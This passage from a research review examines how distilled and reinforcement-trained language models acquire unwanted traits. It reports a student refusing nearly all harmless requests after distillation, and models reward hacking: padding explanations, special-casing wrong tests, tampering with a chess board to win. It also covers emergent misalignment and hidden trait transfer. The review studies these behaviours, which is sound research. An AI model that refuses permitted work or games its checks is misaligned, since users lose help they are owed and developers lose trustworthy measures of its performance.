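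Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, so a test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait the student carries. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it had seen in training. A short test of sampled answers could also miss a trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named a cat in its sampled answers for the first thousand updates, although the probability it gave to "cat" had been rising from the start.

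### What carries the trait

Two lines of work explain how a teacher's preference can pass to a student through numbers. Schrodi and colleagues compared teachers with different traits and found a few positions where the teachers would predict different tokens. Leaving these "divergence tokens" out of the loss mostly removed the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the transfer to a single direction in the model's activations. When the researchers removed the teacher's version of this direction from the training data, the student no longer acquired the trait.

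The signal can be even simpler in small models. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the data with a random one, matching how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's sequences. Training on these scrambled sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Similar scrambling had nearly eliminated the effect in larger chat models, so developers can't rely on shuffling or paraphrasing to work the same way in every model.

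More complicated traits, including a willingness to cheat, can also pass through number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues used a chess environment where the model can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. They made a teacher cheat by adding a vector to its activations, and had it write number sequences. A student trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unbiased or randomly altered teachers.

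That student learned from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, which carry more information than text does. In another of their experiments, a teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text acquired part of this skill, but a student trained only on the text learned just the format of the answers. Training on text alone did improve letter counting, which the student could already do badly, from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Ordinary traces may be better at strengthening something the student can already do than at conveying a complicated new disposition. All of these students shared a base model with their teachers.

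### Misalignment through benign text and on-policy distillation

Askin and colleagues ran the test closest to what a developer would fear. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct teachers to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, then used them to train copies of the original model. One set of training prompts covered 29 everyday subjects, and the other came from MATH. For the everyday prompts, another model filtered out any harmful answers from the teachers. The table gives the percentage of the trained copies' answers that were coherent but misaligned. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

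| Training method | Everyday prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The mathematics examples passed on much less of the misalignment, even though the MATH set was more than six times as large. Some of the rise above 6.7% may also come from fine-tuning itself, since further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. DeepSeek's distillation set is mostly mathematics and programming, and its students didn't share a base model with their teacher. Both facts suggest that the small students inherited little from Dev2 by hidden means, although nobody has measured this.

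On-policy distillation was no safer than fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which is surprising because the student writes all of the text and the teacher only grades it. Askin and colleagues found the same final rate of misalignment when they removed the student's occasional harmful answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the attempts. This suggests that the misalignment didn't come simply from the teacher's grades reinforcing those answers.

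The next experiment separated the teacher's effect from the text's by training students to match one teacher's probabilities on another model's answers. Each student was misaligned on the same kinds of task as its teacher, whichever model had written the answers. The text mainly affected how much of the misalignment transferred. Aligned teachers also brought misaligned students most of the way back to the original model's behaviour.

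Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can also pass a preference between different models, as it did in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Much of this transfer came from a signal that was fairly easy to see. A teacher with a preference for bears gave animal names slightly more probability in many contexts, and the student was trained on those probabilities. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

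Testing the teacher's behaviour isn't a reliable substitute for testing the student's, because two teachers can behave alike and still affect a student differently. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements about a favourite animal from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher ended up about as biased but passed much less of that bias on to the student.

### Traits from the objective and the reward

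A student can also show a trait much more strongly than its teacher does. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen3 student on the probabilities of an 8B teacher, and the student refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, while the teacher refused only 17.5% of them. They used a sequence-level version of on-policy distillation, which compares the models' probabilities for the whole answer instead of one position at a time.

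The objective caused the refusals by favouring openings after which the two models would continue in the same way. If the teacher gives an opening token $v$ the probability $T(v)$, and $K(v)$ is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's possible continuations, the student is in effect learning from a different teacher,

$$\bar{T}(v) \propto T(v)\,e^{-K(v)}.$$

Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models' predictions are probably close once an answer has begun with an apology. Suppose $K$ is 0.1 after a refusing start and 5 after a helpful one. A teacher that starts 17.5% of its answers with a refusal then has the same effect as one that starts 97% of them that way. Token-level distillation, which leaves out $K$, didn't cause the problem.

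Ordinary reinforcement learning has no teacher to copy from, so an unwanted trait must come from the base model, the reward or their interaction. For example, when DeepSeek used a reward model to score helpfulness, the model being trained learned to raise its scores in a way that made it worse at programming contests.

Rewards computed by fixed rules have flaws too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model for the form of its answers to questions about charts. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. This is an extreme example, because the reward ignored correctness altogether.

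*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, training from the same fine-tuned model with several checkers of varying quality. The model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. With an exact checker, its true score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 updates. A weaker checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding an irrelevant feature to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The answers didn't become unusually long, so a developer monitoring their length would have missed the padding.

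Rewarding only outcomes avoided the padding, but the model learned almost nothing because 137 of the 150 updates carried no signal. Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer can provide more signal, but a more informative checker also gives the model more to exploit.

Such exploitation can be hard to detect from the training run alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of the prompts, attempts, scores and updates can't reveal which rewarded answers are correct, because its only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. The reward can rise while the share of exploits grows. The developer needs an independent check, such as hidden tests or human review of a sample.

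### From exploiting a reward to wider misbehaviour

An exploit that affects only one kind of task is mostly a quality problem, but it becomes an alignment problem if the model also starts to behave badly elsewhere. Askin and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to exploit their rewards in realistic training environments became misaligned more generally. Removing the episodes that contained exploits didn't remove the later misalignment, so episodes that looked acceptable still carried part of the trait.

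The training prompt also changed how far the behaviour spread. When researchers told the model that exploiting the reward was acceptable, it still learned to exploit it, but the wider misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the exploits weren't the only cause. The model seems to have generalised from doing something it had reason to think was forbidden. Two students with identical rates of reward exploitation could therefore differ considerably in other respects.

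A distilled student can pick up such a trait without being trained on a reward. In the chess experiment, the trait passed through data unrelated to cheating. In a more ordinary case, the teacher discusses the exploit openly in its reasoning and then gives an honest answer, so a filter that checks only answers would keep the trace.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Each programming problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially. They asked GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant treating a case specially, which it did in 28% of its attempts. They then kept only the honest solutions, inspected them by hand, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o-mini on them without that instruction.

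The student became more likely to cheat on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had trained on was honest. When the researchers left the original instruction in the training prompts, the same answers made the student cheat less.

The reasoning traces may explain this. In about half of them, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to work around a wrong expected result, then decided to write the correct function first. Training on these traces without the original instruction teaches the student to think about the tests unprompted, and on another problem that thinking can lead it to cheat.

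Hidden signals of the kind Cloud and colleagues found could have contributed, since the teacher and student were the same model. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same data. The training increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every case, though, the student cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. This suggests the effect isn't purely subliminal, and the visible reasoning probably carries part of it. Training on the programs alone would test this directly.

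The evidence is limited to 146 examples, all from one kind of task. Azarbal and colleagues also point out that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as normal training on dishonest ones, but that comparison is uneven. Normal training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the student could have learned to cheat only when told to. They don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models exploit rewards.

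DeepSeek trained Dev2 with rewards for passing tests, then filtered its programming traces mainly by whether the final program was correct. If Dev2 sometimes considered special-casing a test before writing a sound solution, those traces would have stayed in the set. DeepSeek doesn't report how often that happened. A developer could reduce the risk of passing this habit to the student model by filtering the reasoning too, although that would discard some useful traces and wouldn't remove hidden signals.

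### Language mixing and readable reasoning

DeepSeek tracked language mixing, an unintended trait, through both distillation and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model knew several and the reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for the proportion of a trace written in the intended language. It also filtered mixed-language traces out of the distillation set.

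The trait nevertheless came back when DeepSeek applied further reinforcement learning to its distilled 7B model without the language reward. The reward for correct answers did not maintain the readable habits that filtering had given the student, and its traces became less consistent as training went on. With the language reward, the traces stayed consistent, but the model's programming scores were slightly lower.

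Reinforcement learning brought out the student's language switching, but the origin of this trait is uncertain. Qwen's pretraining included a lot of Chinese and English text, so the student could already switch languages before DeepSeek distilled it. The student could also have inherited a slight tendency from its teacher that the filter missed. Running the same reinforcement learning on the base model without distillation would help distinguish these explanations.

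A readable trace isn't necessarily truthful, meaning that it may not report what actually led to the answer. A distilled student may write that it is checking a result because its teacher often wrote this, whether or not the check affects the answer. A student trained on outcomes gets no reward for describing its reasoning truthfully, and rewarding the description can also fail if the reward measures it badly, as the padded explanations show. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made reasoning correct more often, which is encouraging, but a valid argument can still leave out the real reason for an answer.

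None of these studies compares truthfulness in distilled and reinforcement-trained students from the same base model. A study could do so by adding a hint to some questions, selecting the cases where the hint changed a student's answer, and counting how often the student's trace mentions the hint. The questions would need to be similarly difficult for both students, because a student needs the hint less when it can solve the problem without it.

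### An experiment on the origin of a trait

To find where a trait comes from, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same questions, some by distillation and one by reinforcement learning. They would choose a trait they can measure well, such as special-casing faulty tests, and record how often the base model shows it. They would then prepare two teachers that perform equally well on the questions and differ only in that trait. Each teacher would write traces for a different student, while a third student would learn from rewards alone. The same filter would remove wrong answers and visible signs of the trait from both sets of traces.

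If only the student of the teacher with the trait acquired it, the trait must have come from that teacher. If only the third student acquired it, reinforcement learning would be responsible. If both distilled students acquired it but the base model lacked it, that would suggest that the cause was something the two sets of traces had in common, or fine-tuning itself. Repeating the experiment with teachers from the student's own model family and from another would show how much a shared starting point contributes. Training all the distilled students with reinforcement learning would show whether rewards strengthen or remove an inherited trait.

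Researchers have already done several parts of this separately.

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers that differ only in one trait | Askin and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues | A comparison with reinforcement learning from the same base |
| Teachers from other model families | Tang and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues | Harmful traits in long reasoning traces |
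| Traces with honest answers and suspicious reasoning | Azarbal and colleagues | Training on the answers without the reasoning |
| Both methods on the same base and questions | Javaheri and colleagues | Any measurement of traits besides accuracy |
| Reinforcement learning after distillation | DeepSeek's test of language mixing | The same training on the undistilled base |

Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended much more on the random seed used to generate the teacher's data than on the seed used to train the student. The experiment should therefore generate several sets of traces from each teacher and train a separate student on each set. Otherwise, chance variation between sets could be mistaken for a difference between teachers.
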